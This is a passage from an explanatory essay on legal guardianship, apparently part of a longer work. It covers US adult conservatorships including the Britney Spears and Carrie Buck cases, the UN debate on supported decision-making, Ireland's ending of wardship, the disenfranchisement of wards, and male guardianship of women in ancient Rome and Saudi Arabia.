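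*The Wards of Public Guardians* (Teaster, 2002) describes Annie Scott, a widow of about 90 who had been diagnosed with dementia and lived in a nursing home but wanted her own apartment. "My mind has come back," she said. "I remember everything." As a ward, she had no legal power to decide where to live, and she may have been mistaken about her memory. Somebody would have had to spend time with her to find out, but the public guardians in the study had between 28 and 45 wards each.

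### Britney Spears

In 2008, a Los Angeles court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship of her person and her estate after she had a mental health crisis. Her father, Jamie Spears, ran it for most of the next thirteen years. She kept recording and touring, and performed in Las Vegas for four years. Her earnings went into an estate she did not control. The estate paid the conservators and the lawyers for all parties, and was worth nearly $60 million by 2021.

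When Britney Spears's conservatorship began, she tried to hire a lawyer. The judge decided that she lacked the capacity to choose one and appointed another, who represented her until 2021. When she did speak to the court, she spoke behind closed doors and under seal, according to DW's *Britney Spears asks judge to end her conservatorship*. She later said she had not known she could petition to end the conservatorship.

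On 23 June 2021, Britney Spears addressed the court in public for the first time. According to LBC's *Britney Spears' conservatorship statement in full* (2021), she said that her conservators had made her keep a contraceptive device although she wanted another child, and that she had been given lithium against her wishes. The court later ended the conservatorship without ruling on these allegations.

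Her main argument was simpler: "I shouldn't be in a conservatorship if I can work." That doesn't quite follow, because California's test for control of an estate is about managing money and resisting fraud, and someone who can sing for two hours a night may still be easy to cheat. But it is a strong argument against a conservatorship as broad as hers, which also covered her medical care and whether she could marry. Her work also gave the people around her a reason to keep the conservatorship going, because her earnings kept replenishing the estate, while fees shrink most wards' estates.

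In July 2021 the judge let Britney Spears choose her own lawyer, after thirteen years with one the court had chosen. On 7 September her father, who had defended the conservatorship for years, petitioned to end it, and on 29 September the judge suspended him as conservator, according to Brooklyn Law School's *“Toxic” Family Feud*. The conservatorship ended on 12 November, four months after the change of lawyer. DW's *US judge ends Britney Spears conservatorship* (2021) records that nobody objected. The new lawyer and the publicity, including the fans outside the courthouse, must both have helped, but ordinary wards don't get that publicity.

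### Carrie Buck

Control over a ward's fertility has a much worse history. In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing the sterilisation of people in state institutions whom officials considered to have hereditary "feeble-mindedness" or insanity. Carrie Buck, a teenager in foster care, had become pregnant. She said a relative of her foster parents had raped her. The foster parents had her committed to the State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, which picked her to test the law.

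On paper, Virginia's 1924 sterilization law gave Carrie Buck notice, a hearing before the board of the institution where she was held, a guardian to act for her and an appeal to the courts. Her guardian appealed, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. But her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a former member of the institution's board and a friend of the man who had drafted the law. The historian Paul Lombardo, who reconstructed the case decades later, found that Whitehead had called no witnesses for her.

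In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight to one. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that sterilising Carrie Buck would serve both her welfare and society's, and compared the operation to compulsory vaccination. He said of Buck, her mother and her baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll, that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

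A doctor at the Colony sterilised Buck that October. States sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws during the twentieth century. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled Buck v. Bell, though the states have repealed the laws it encouraged. Unlike Mary Ann Crouse, who was sent to the Philadelphia House of Refuge without a trial, Buck had a guardian, a lawyer and hearings in three courts. These did not protect her because her lawyer sided with the Colony.

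### Counting the wards

The usual estimate is that about 1.3 million American adults have a guardian or conservator, and that courts oversee at least $50 billion of their property. The National Center for State Courts extrapolated both figures from the few states with reasonably reliable counts. The Center's *Limitations of "official" statistics* explains that its earlier estimate, published in 2011, was 1.5 million and was based on data from four states. The drop from 1.5 to 1.3 million is therefore very weak evidence that guardianship is becoming rarer.

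Adult guardianships are poorly counted because of how courts keep records. Some courts record them together with children's guardianships or the estates of people who have died. Counties in the same state use different software. Court systems also tend to track a case only until the judge decides it, but the important part of a guardianship comes after the decision and may last for decades.

Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, interviewed and surveyed state court officials for the Justice Department. At least 14 states could readily produce a total number of cases, which was progress, but none of the officials could say how many guardians had been found to have abused a ward. A 2014 survey found that 64% of courts had acted against at least one guardian in the previous three years, but that figure doesn't show how many guardians each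 court acted against or how many it oversaw. Nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from such figures, so claims that abuse is rampant or rare are largely guesswork.

### What guardianship prevents

Most guardians, unlike Parks, are relatives, friends or acquaintances of the ward. They made up about three-quarters of guardians in a 2014 survey of courts, and most of them do a tiring job for little or no money. A person with advanced dementia may need an operation, a nursing-home place and someone with authority to pay for both. If they never signed a power of attorney, a document appointing someone to act for them, it is too late to sign one.

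Wards also need protection from people who are not their guardians. Each year, roughly one in six older people living at home experience some form of abuse. After reviewing press accounts, Teaster and colleagues concluded that financial exploitation is more likely to happen through the misuse of powers of attorney and to involve relatives or carers who are not guardians. A relative with a power of attorney can empty an account without reporting to a judge. A guardian can revoke that authority and sue for the money. One professional guardian told the National Council on Disability that for someone being exploited, guardianship is often "the only way to protect them".

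This is the best argument for keeping guardianship rather than simply replacing it with private arrangements. But a limited order over Ruth's bank account would stop the nephew just as well, so the argument doesn't justify full orders, short hearings or unread financial reports from guardians.

Relatives are not always safer guardians than professionals. In a Minnesota study of 31 cases of financial exploitation, 24 involved a family member, most often the victim's child. That share is close to the proportion of guardians who are relatives or friends, so it gives no strong reason to trust either group more than the other. Judges often appoint professionals because the family is fighting over the person's money or has already taken some of it.

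### Reforms

American guardianship law has tended to change after scandals. In 1987 an Associated Press investigation described courts removing old people's rights in minutes, and many states rewrote their laws. Thirty years later the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model laws for the states, issued the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017). It forbids guardianship where something less restrictive, such as supported decision-making, would meet the person's needs. It makes limited orders easier to request and requires guardians to write a plan for each ward. Wards must be told within 14 days of the appointment that they have the right to seek restoration of their rights. If a ward produces some initial evidence for restoration, the guardianship ends unless its supporters prove by clear and convincing evidence that it should continue.

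That last rule would remove much of Ruth's difficulty, but a uniform act is law only in states whose legislatures adopt it. Maine adopted it in 2018 and Washington in 2019.

Other states have passed laws to address faults that their own scandals exposed. In 2017, Nevada gave everyone facing guardianship a lawyer, adopted a bill of rights for wards and set up an office to check on guardians. In 2020, Florida required guardians to get a court's approval before signing a do-not-resuscitate order for a ward, after a man died in hospital under an order that his professional guardian had refused to lift. In 2021, California told courts to let people facing conservatorship have the lawyer they prefer, even if they lack the capacity to hire one. Spears had asked for her preferred lawyer in 2008. A second California law, in 2022, required judges to consider alternatives before imposing a conservatorship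 and made conservatorships easier to end.

In the same year as Nevada's reforms, Utah moved in the other direction, dropping the requirement that an adult child have a lawyer in some cases where the parents seek guardianship. Supporters wanted to spare families the cost. The American Civil Liberties Union sued because an adult child who disagreed with the parents would have nobody to argue their side.

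Congress has mostly left guardianship to the states. The Elder Abuse Prevention and Prosecution Act (2017) required the Attorney General to publish best practices and a model law, and required every federal court district to have a coordinator for elder abuse cases. After Britney Spears's testimony, two members of the House proposed the FREE Act, which would have let wards ask to replace a private guardian with a public one without first proving misconduct. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. A Guardianship Bill of Rights Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2023, also lapsed at the end of its Congress.

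Better supervision of guardians depends on funding as much as on law. Minnesota requires guardians of property to file their accounts online, and professional auditors check them. State court leaders told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that other states had tried to copy the system but none had succeeded, mainly because they could not pay for it.

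## Attempts to replace guardianship with support

Most American reformers want guardianship to be rarer and better supervised, but a more radical movement wants to abolish it for adults. That movement relies mainly on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Most countries have ratified the Convention, but the United States has only signed it.

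Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life" and obliges states to provide any support people need to use that capacity. It doesn't mention guardianship, but its fourth paragraph requires measures relating to legal capacity to last for the shortest time possible and be reviewed regularly and independently. Some governments take this as permission to keep guardianship for hard cases, since it would be odd to put a time limit on help alone. When they ratified the Convention, Australia, Canada and Ireland declared that they understood it to allow decisions on another person's behalf.

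The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the Convention, rejected that reading in 2014. In its view, people have legal capacity "simply by virtue of being human", and no lack of mental capacity, real or supposed, justifies taking it away. The Committee wants to abolish systems that remove legal capacity, even for a single decision, allow someone else to appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, and base decisions on what others believe is in the person's best interests. It would therefore also abolish limited guardianship, which American reformers recommend for people like Ruth. The Committee also considers a state non-compliant if it sets up support but keeps guardianship in reserve. Its general comments influence courts and governments but do not bind them.

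### The case for universal legal capacity

The Committee has two objections to testing whether a person can understand and weigh information. First, officials test only disabled people. A healthy adult can put his savings into a friend's restaurant without being tested. Second, testing relies on the assumption that officials can measure the inner workings of a mind, and a person who fails loses a basic right.

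Even a perfectly accurate test of capacity would not explain why someone who fails it should lose the decision instead of getting help with it. *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* treats capacity as a combination of the person's own abilities and the assistance available to them. On this view, support is a "reasonable accommodation", disability law's term for adjustments such as ramps. Helping a person decide, instead of having a guardian decide for them, is like giving an employee who can't climb the stairs a ramp instead of sending someone else to do their job.

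A practical argument against guardianship is that people learn to make decisions partly by making bad ones, and guardianship takes away that practice. The Committee wants support to build a person's skills so that they need less support later.

### Coma, psychosis and persuasive friends

A person in a coma cannot make any decision, however much support is available. The Committee says that if serious efforts to discover someone's wishes fail, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences. This is close to substituted judgment, but without the fallback on best interests that Washington State allows guardians. A woman with a profound disability from birth, however, may never have expressed any view relevant to heart surgery. Whoever decides for her will presumably consider what is good for her, even if the law calls the decision an interpretation of her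 will.

Psychosis is a harder case because the person does express a will. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues object that the Committee's position rules out involuntary treatment, all substitute decision-making and the diversion of mentally ill defendants away from the criminal courts. They argue that this threatens disabled people's own rights to health, liberty, justice and life, and could increase stigma. The concern about liberty makes sense because, without diversion, a man whose delusion leads him to attack a stranger may go to prison instead of hospital.

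One reply is that people can plan ahead. The Committee wants everyone to be able to write instructions for a future crisis and decide when they take effect, without requiring a finding of incapacity. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder could write that if she goes three nights without sleep, her sister should take her credit cards. But she may then demand them back, and the Committee also holds that others must respect a person's autonomy at all times, including in a crisis. It does not explain which of the two instructions her sister should follow.

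Not all UN bodies share its view. According to *Surveying the Geneva impasse*, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, accepted in 2014 that a state may detain a disabled person as a last resort to prevent serious harm, with proper safeguards. A hospital that holds a suicidal patient can therefore follow one committee's guidance and violate the other's. *A key not a straitjacket (2020)* proposes as a compromise that states pass interim laws that still permit some coercion but set deadlines for ending it.

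Support also has to be voluntary. According to *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, the Committee requires support to be open to everyone, without a test of mental capacity. Someone with advancing dementia who insists she needs no help can therefore refuse it and keep full control of her savings.

If she does accept help, the helper may exploit her. The Committee acknowledges that people who rely on others are more exposed to undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A patient swindler may show none of these signs. A guardian at least has to file accounts, though they may go unread. An informal supporter files nothing, and the victim signs the cheques. Defenders of support reply, correctly, that any adult can be cheated and can sue afterwards, but by then the money may be gone. It would be better to build protection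 into the support agreement, as some of the new laws try to do.

### Selling a flat

Suppose Nora, a forty-five-year-old with a mild intellectual disability, wants to sell her flat in Cork so that she can live near her friends in Galway. As a ward, she would have needed the High Court's approval. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, provides three levels of help instead.

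If Nora can follow the sale once somebody explains it, she can sign an agreement naming her friend Maeve as her decision-making assistant. Maeve collects the valuations and explains that the highest bidder has to sell a house first and might drop out. She also helps Nora give instructions to the solicitor. Nora alone makes the decision and signs the contract.

If Nora needs somebody to work through the decision with her, she can make Maeve her co-decision-maker. They register an agreement with the Decision Support Service, the public body that supervises these arrangements, and must then make the decision jointly. A sale by either of them alone is void. Maeve can refuse to sign only if she foresees serious harm to Nora or someone else, not because she thinks Nora should hold out for more money. She must also send the Service a report every year. Nobody can later challenge the sale on the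 ground that Nora lacked capacity. This protects the buyer and also helps Nora, whose right to sell is of little use if buyers and banks are afraid to deal with her.

If Nora cannot decide even with Maeve's help, a court can appoint a decision-making representative to sell the flat for her. The representative must follow her will and preferences as far as practicable. The Courts Service's *Discharge of wardship* describes this as the arrangement closest to wardship, and it is still substitute decision-making under the UN Committee's definition.

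The court can also override the family's wishes when it chooses a representative. The Irish Times' *Judge appoints independent decision makers instead of siblings* (2024) describes a widow with dementia who had a home, an apartment and three pensions. Her family argued that they were best placed to promote her wishes, but the health service disagreed, and the judge appointed two professionals.

### Peru, Colombia and Spain

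Peru went further than Ireland in September 2018, when a legislative decree ended guardianship on the ground of disability, such as Down's syndrome. Adults choose their own supporters and decide what those supporters may do. A judge can appoint a supporter only if the person cannot express their wishes, and only after real efforts to find them out. The decree kept restrictions on spendthrifts, habitual drunkards, and people in a coma who had not already named a supporter. Spendthrifts can therefore still have a guardian, as they could in Roman law.

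Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 bans new guardianships of adults. Someone in Nora's position can instead make a support agreement before a notary, which can last up to five years. The notary must first speak to her alone, which gives her a chance to say if her supporter is bullying her. If the agreement covers the sale of her flat, the sale is valid only if she uses the support, but she need not take the supporter's advice. The law gave family judges until August 2024 to call in everyone already under guardianship for review.

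Spain's Law 8/2021 abolished judicial declarations of incapacity and the full guardianship of adults. It kept a more limited office, the *curatela*, whose holder normally assists but can represent the person in exceptional cases. Within days of the law taking effect in September 2021, the Spanish Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who hoarded rubbish in his home and refused all help. The judges ordered support against his will, reasoning that his disorder kept him from seeing what was happening to him and that leaving him alone would be a social cruelty.

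Courts have always justified guardianship in much the same way. But the order dealt with his hoarding and care and left him most of his other rights, so he was still considerably better off than a full ward.

### Ireland's remaining wards

A law that covers only future cases leaves existing wards under wardship. Irish courts had made adults of "unsound mind" wards under an 1871 statute, and the new Act gave the High Court three years from 26 April 2023 to discharge them all.

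*The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026), a study by the National Disability Authority, a state agency, reports that the court's records listed 2,173 adult wards at the start, 277 of whom had already died. Another 166 people became wards later because the Act let earlier applications go ahead. By the end of November 2025, after thirty-one months, the court had discharged 250 people, only about one in eight of the living wards, and 210 more had died. That left 1,602 wards.

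Most of the people who were discharged still had someone with power to decide for them. The court appointed representatives for 195 of the 250, arranged co-decision-makers for 22 and discharged 33 with no formal support. Representatives must follow different rules from the old guardians, and a court must review the person's capacity within three years. But in five of the discharges that the Authority's researchers observed, the person could have made decisions with a co-decision-maker and got a representative only because nobody suitable was willing or able to help.

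The researchers watched 66 hearings, which lasted 26 minutes on average. Twenty-six of the wards did not attend, and those who did rarely said much, though lawyers had usually visited them beforehand. Judges appointed 49 representatives at these hearings, 35 of whom were professionals.

Wards themselves made only 50 of the 958 discharge applications by the end of 2025, according to the Courts Service's *Annual Report 2025*. Many wards told the Authority that they did not know what was happening. Many guardians were worried about money, because the court had managed the wards' funds and families trusted it to keep doing so. The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026) reports the same concern. Unlike buyers in the Court of Wards, most of these families were not profiting from wardship. They preferred a safe arrangement they knew to a freer,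 unfamiliar one.

The president of the High Court also opposed forcing people out of wardship. In March 2025 he told a reporter that it was "pretty incongruous" to "have to force people to restore their autonomy" (The Irish Times, 2025). His objection has some force, but most wards could not easily apply to leave without help, and the decision to stay was often the guardian's.

By mid-March 2026 applications had begun for every remaining ward, but some 1,400 were still waiting, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Looming wardship deadline can’t be met without disruption* (2026). Just before the deadline, Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, passed the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which lets judges extend the time in individual cases, but for most wards to no later than 25 October 2027. Total discharges had risen from 286 at the end of December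 to 326 a month later (the later figure is from Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2026)). Unless the pace then rose sharply, most of the 1,400 were still wards in late 2026.

A rushed discharge can also go wrong. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports the case of Ava, a woman born in 1996 with schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability, who became a ward in 2022 despite the objections of her mother and half-sister. When the High Court discharged her, it appointed a professional representative, although Ava wanted her father. The half-sister argued that Ava's lawyer was not independent because he had also acted for Ava's official guardian. In October 2026 the Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the Act, and the application has to be heard again. Ms Justice Hyland blamed a failure to carry out the Act's requirements and found no defect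 in the system of representation itself.

The end of wardship also left a gap in the law on detention. The Act gave the High Court no power to make new detention orders for wards, and Parliament had passed no separate law. Judges have filled the gap with their "inherent jurisdiction", a protective power derived from the constitution. The Authority found that applications under this jurisdiction were taking up a lot of court time.

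### What the evaluations measured

There is little evidence on whether supported decision-making works. The Irish study is one of the more careful accounts, but only five of its participants had completed their discharge. These five spoke of freedom and living more independently, but also of fearing the responsibility. Eleven of the 27 people the researchers met could not contribute to an interview, so their guardians spoke instead. Researchers therefore have the most difficulty interviewing the people who are hardest to support.

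Pilot projects elsewhere have had similar limits. One in Massachusetts followed nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who chose supporters they trusted. The evaluators reported greater confidence among the participants and no sign of abuse. These results are encouraging, but the project had no comparison group, and nine volunteers who already had people they trusted are a poor test of how isolated people would fare. Studies of this kind mostly measure how people feel about their decisions, and seldom whether they lost money, became ill or simply did what the supporter wanted.

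The best trials concern one narrow form of support, written plans for a future psychiatric crisis. A 2016 meta-analysis of four randomised trials, with 1,102 patients in total, found 23% fewer compulsory admissions among patients with such plans. The largest trial, led in England by Freeman's co-author Graham Thornicroft, had 569 patients and found almost no difference. In that trial, 18% of patients with a plan were admitted compulsorily, compared with 20% of those without one. Crisis plans may well help, but these results do not come close to showing that a country could do without compulsory treatment.

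The evidence for guardianship is no better, so nobody can compare the two systems on safety. Trying support first seems reasonable for people like Nora, who can state a preference and have someone to help them. There is hardly any evidence either way for people with advanced dementia and no friends.

### The vote

Taking away a ward's vote is harder to justify than taking control of the ward's house. A guardian can stop a swindler from buying the house cheaply, but losing the vote protects the ward from very little. No other adult has to pass a test to vote, though the usual justification for excluding wards is that elections need voters who understand them. Officials have also applied the idea of wardship to people who were not individually incapacitated, as Arizona did to keep Native Americans from voting until 1948.

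Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression, came under partial guardianship in 2005. He looked after himself adequately but was sometimes irresponsible with money. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, so he could not vote in the 2006 election. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state could not take the vote from everyone under partial guardianship without a judge considering each person's case.

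The ruling left room for a ban that followed an individual assessment. In 2013 the UN disability committee rejected such bans too, in a complaint by six other Hungarians, because only disabled people would have to undergo the assessment. The European Court of Human Rights did not adopt the committee's position. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (February 2021), it upheld a rule that barred people whom a court had fully deprived of legal capacity from voting in national elections. The Danish rule affected far fewer people than the Hungarian one, well under one adult in a thousand, and each had been through a court hearing. Three months later, in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain*, the court voted six to one to uphold a Spanish judge's decision to disenfranchise a young woman with an intellectual disability. The judge had questioned her and concluded that she did not understand elections and that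 others could easily influence her. Many other voters would give a judge the same impression, but judges question only those whose families have gone to court about another matter.

Takumi Nagoya, a Japanese woman with Down's syndrome, had voted regularly since she was twenty. In 2007 her father became her guardian to protect her property, and under Japanese law this automatically barred her from voting. The Tokyo District Court ruled the ban unconstitutional in March 2013. Parliament repealed it two months later, which restored the vote to about 136,000 people in time for that July's election.

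In December 2018, Spain restored the right to vote to about 100,000 people, including Caamaño Valle's daughter. More than two years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain had been entitled to take that right away from her.

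## Women under male guardians in Rome and Saudi Arabia

In ancient Rome, an adult woman could need a guardian simply because she was a woman, and in Saudi Arabia a woman still needs one to marry. Both are cases of group wardship, which a woman cannot end by showing that she is competent. An American or Irish adult, by contrast, becomes a ward only after someone persuades a judge that she cannot manage her own affairs.

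### What a Roman guardian could block

A Roman woman came under guardianship (*tutela mulierum*) once she had no living father or grandfather with authority over her, unless she was under her husband's legal control, as few wives were by the late Republic. Her guardian had much less power than Ruth's. He could only give or withhold consent to certain acts, and did not manage her property or choose her home. According to *The End of Tutela Mulierum* (Arjava, 2024), she needed his consent to make a will, free a slave, take on a debt or other obligation, or carry out one of the old formal transactions. She also needed it to sell land in Italy, or the slaves and working animals that farmed it. She could spend money and sell gold or provincial land without asking him.

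The usual explanation for keeping adult women under guardianship in Rome was that they were light-minded and easily deceived. The jurist Gaius, in his second-century AD law textbook, the *Institutes*, called this "specious rather than true". He wrote that adult women ran their own affairs and that the guardian often consented only for form's sake. Sometimes a magistrate, the praetor, ordered him to consent against his will.

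The guardian's interest in inheriting explains which acts required his consent better than women's supposed light-mindedness does. By default, the guardian was the woman's nearest male relative in her father's line, who would also inherit if she died without a will. He could protect his expected inheritance by refusing consent to a will or a sale of land. Gaius acknowledged this motive in the case of freedwomen, whose former owners became their guardians and had a claim on their estates.

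### How Roman guardianship lost its force

Augustus, the first emperor, wanted citizens to have more children, so his marriage laws released a freeborn woman from guardianship after three births and a freedwoman after four. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that women were too light-minded to sell a farm on their own, since giving birth would hardly have changed their judgment. Arjava estimates that a woman who lived to menopause bore four to six children on average, many of whom died young, so most freeborn women would have qualified by their late twenties.

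The emperor Claudius abolished automatic guardianship by male-line relatives for freeborn women, which removed most of the guardians who stood to inherit from the women they supervised. A woman could also ask for a substitute if her guardian was away, or change guardians through a fictitious sale. With her guardian's consent, she "sold" herself to a man who transferred her to the person she had chosen, who then freed her and became her new guardian.

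Some women acted independently well before these reforms. *Tutela Mulierum* (Szabó, 2009) describes a letter of 58 BC in which Cicero, then in exile, begged his wife Terentia not to sell a country property. He appealed to their son's interests and never mentioned a guardian. About 150 years later, Pliny the Younger described selling land to a woman named Corellia, also without mentioning a guardian. Szabó infers from these omissions that a guardian's consent had become a formality. Two letters are thin evidence, but they are consistent with what Gaius wrote.

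In 263 an Egyptian woman, Aurelia Thaisous, petitioned the Roman governor to record her right to act without a guardian. She cited her children and added that she could read and write with ease. Arjava notes that literacy had no bearing on the exemption.

By then the rules no longer made much sense. Nearly all free inhabitants of the empire had received Roman citizenship in 212, and most of the new citizens' land lay outside Italy. A woman in Egypt could therefore sell her whole farm without a guardian but still needed one to formally transfer her donkey.

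Guardianship remained a burden for freedwomen. Most gained their freedom only after the age of thirty, which left little time for the four more births that would exempt them, and the praetor could not easily overrule a former owner. Until AD 178, a former owner could refuse to let a freedwoman make a will and then inherit ahead of her children.

Arjava concludes that Constantine abolished the guardianship of women between 320 and 325. The text of the law is lost, but Egyptian documents show its effect. From 300 to 325, women claim the exemption for mothers in almost one surviving document a year, and in almost none after that. Some of the old control later returned through custom, and by the sixth century Egyptian husbands were acting as their wives' guardians with no basis in imperial law, while widows managed their own affairs.

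### Permission in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi system covered much more of a woman's daily life than the Roman one. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), every woman had a male guardian, normally her father or husband but sometimes a brother or son. A widow might therefore need permission from her own son. One 25-year-old woman told the organisation that women lived inside "the boxes our dads or husbands draw for us".

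Dawn's *Despite reforms, Saudi women's lives continue being dictated by male guardianship* (2016) reports that a woman could not get a passport, travel abroad, marry or leave prison without a male relative's consent. iKNOW Politics' *Human Rights Watch Analyzes Women's Decision-Making in Saudi Arabia* adds that employers and hospitals might ask for consent too. The Week's *The laws on what women can* describes state institutions for "delinquent" girls and young women, who could leave only if a guardian or male relative approved. This rule was especially dangerous for women who had left home because of their families.

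Saudi officials sometimes denied that these requirements existed. In June 2009 the government told the UN Human Rights Council that male guardianship was not a legal requirement, and the Health Ministry denied that women needed permission for surgery. Common Dreams (2009) reported evidence from Human Rights Watch and the newspaper *Al-Watan* that women did need permission. An unwritten requirement is hard to challenge because there is no text to quote and nobody has to defend it.

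The Interior Ministry's online service, Absher, made it easier for men to exercise guardianship. Saudis also use it to renew documents and pay fines. A man could open a list of his dependants on his phone and allow a woman to travel once, repeatedly or until a chosen date. He could also withdraw his permission, and could receive a text message when she used her passport at the border. In early 2019 American politicians and human rights groups pressed Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, but both companies kept it. Absher saved willing guardians a trip to a government office, and a few women got hold of their guardians' phones and gave themselves permission to leave.

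### What changed in 2019 and 2022

In August 2019 the Saudi government let women aged 21 and over obtain passports and travel abroad without a guardian's permission. This ended the travel controls on adult women for which the government app Absher had become notorious. The government also let them register births, marriages and divorces, according to Rainbo's *Women's Rights in Saudi Arabia*.

Three years later a Personal Status Law, described in Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2023), put the rest of the system into writing. Guardianship generally ends at 18, but a male guardian must still conclude a woman's marriage contract, whatever her age and even if she has been married before. He cannot marry her to someone she has refused. If he blocks a marriage she wants, she can ask a judge to appoint another guardian or to act as one himself, though Human Rights Watch found that judges often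 deferred to the guardian's opinion of the suitor. A man needs no guardian to marry and may have up to four wives.

After the wedding, the wife must obey her husband in a "reasonable manner". She can lose her right to food, housing and clothing at his expense if she refuses, without a "legitimate excuse", to have sex with him, live in his home or travel with him. He can divorce her by telling her so. To divorce him, she has to prove one of a limited set of grounds in court or get his agreement, usually by paying him, and he can withhold his agreement to get money. The father remains the children's default guardian even when they live with their mother.

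Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman praised the law as a "major qualitative leap" for women's empowerment (Amnesty International, 2024). Codification has some merit, because judges previously applied their own readings of Islamic law and a woman could not predict which one she would get. But the new law leaves words such as "harm" undefined, so a wife seeking a divorce still depends heavily on the judge. The law has also made guardianship harder to deny than it was in 2009.

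Saudi regulations issued in February 2025 gave women more legal remedies against an obstructive guardian. Equality Now's *Saudi Arabia’s New Personal Status Law* (2025) reports that a woman can now ask to replace an unjust or negligent guardian before she has a suitor, and that courts can override an unreasonable objection to her marriage. Roman praetors had a similar power over guardians, and Gaius thought this power showed how little reason there was for women to have guardians.

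In 2026 a Saudi woman over 21 can drive, hold a passport and travel abroad without a relative's permission, but she still cannot contract her own marriage. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that women also still needed a guardian's permission to leave prison, even after completing their sentences, and that men could still bring cases against wives and daughters for "disobedience".

### An experiment in Riyadh

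In 2011, Saudi law stopped requiring women to have a guardian's permission to work, but many employers still asked for it and husbands commonly had the final say. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether husbands were reluctant to let their wives work because they disapproved or because they thought other men did.

In October 2017 researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a Riyadh hotel, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew about half of his group. Each answered an anonymous questionnaire on his phone and guessed how many of the others agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average the men guessed 63%, but 87% had agreed, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

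The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among those who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Nearly all the increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them.

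| Wife's activity outside the home, as reported by her husband | Husband not shown the figure | Husband shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Had an interview | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Had a job | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews are too large to put down to chance, but the difference in jobs could be due to chance. The husbands supplied all these answers, and some may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. To avoid that problem, in a second experiment a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About a third of these women chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others, and company records show that more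 of them turned up.

Men might have overstated their support even in an anonymous survey. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some respondents in the national survey a list of opinions, including one on women's work, and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal which ones. Comparing these totals with totals for a list without that item put support at 80%, almost the same as the direct question had.

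*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely repeats the finding among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but the pattern differs markedly for questions about how women's work affects the family. A husband may agree fairly easily that women should be allowed to work but still object when his own wife wants a job.

The experiment suggests that many guardians enforced a rule they did not personally support. A husband who agreed with his wife could still keep her at home because he assumed the neighbours disapproved.

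### More women at work

In 2017 about 18% of Saudi women were working or looking for work. According to official figures, the share was about 33% by the end of 2020, and it has stayed near 35% since. The rise was remarkably fast, but it is hard to say how much of it came from loosening guardianship.

The timing is evidence against giving the law most of the credit. Six years after the 2011 change, few women were in the labour force, and participation had begun to rise before the travel reform of August 2019. Around the same time, the government also lifted the ban on women driving, in June 2018, pushed companies to replace foreign workers with Saudis, and subsidised childcare and journeys to work. Living costs rose, which made a second income more useful. The government's measures applied across the country, so there is no unaffected group of women for comparison. For a woman seeking a job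 in Riyadh, transport to work probably helped more than permission to travel abroad. The reforms may also have had an effect a little like that of the researchers' figure, by showing husbands across the country that women's work had become respectable.

### Relatives and rulers

Roman and Saudi guardians have mostly been relatives, and affection must have made many of them lenient. But a woman's legal position was the same whether her guardian was kind or harsh, and her protection depended on a magistrate or judge who was also a man. Roman guardianship weakened once most guardians no longer stood to inherit. A Saudi husband has a more direct interest in his wife's obedience, and the 2022 law supports that interest.

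Rulers made the reforms in both countries, largely for their own reasons. Augustus wanted more births, and the Saudi government wanted more women in the workforce as part of its plan to depend less on oil. This may explain why Saudi women gained control over travel and work sooner than over marriage, which matters less to the economy. Saudi women, unlike the landowners who ended the Court of Wards, had no part in making the law that governed them. They had campaigned for decades for a written family law, but the government adopted the 2022 law without first publishing the draft.

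Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive, was in prison when the driving ban ended. According to accounts that Human Rights Watch considers credible, she and other activists were tortured there. Saudi women gained the right to travel without a guardian's permission in 2019. In 2023, al-Hathloul was free on a suspended sentence, but the state had banned her from leaving the country.

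## Native Americans as wards of the United States

The idea that Native Americans are wards of the United States comes from court opinions, not from any statute. It began as a comparison in an 1831 opinion, and later judges turned it into a power to govern tribes without their consent. Because of it, tribes lost much of their land and Native Americans in Arizona could not vote until 1948, although tribes have also used it to win money from the government.

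### Marshall's comparison

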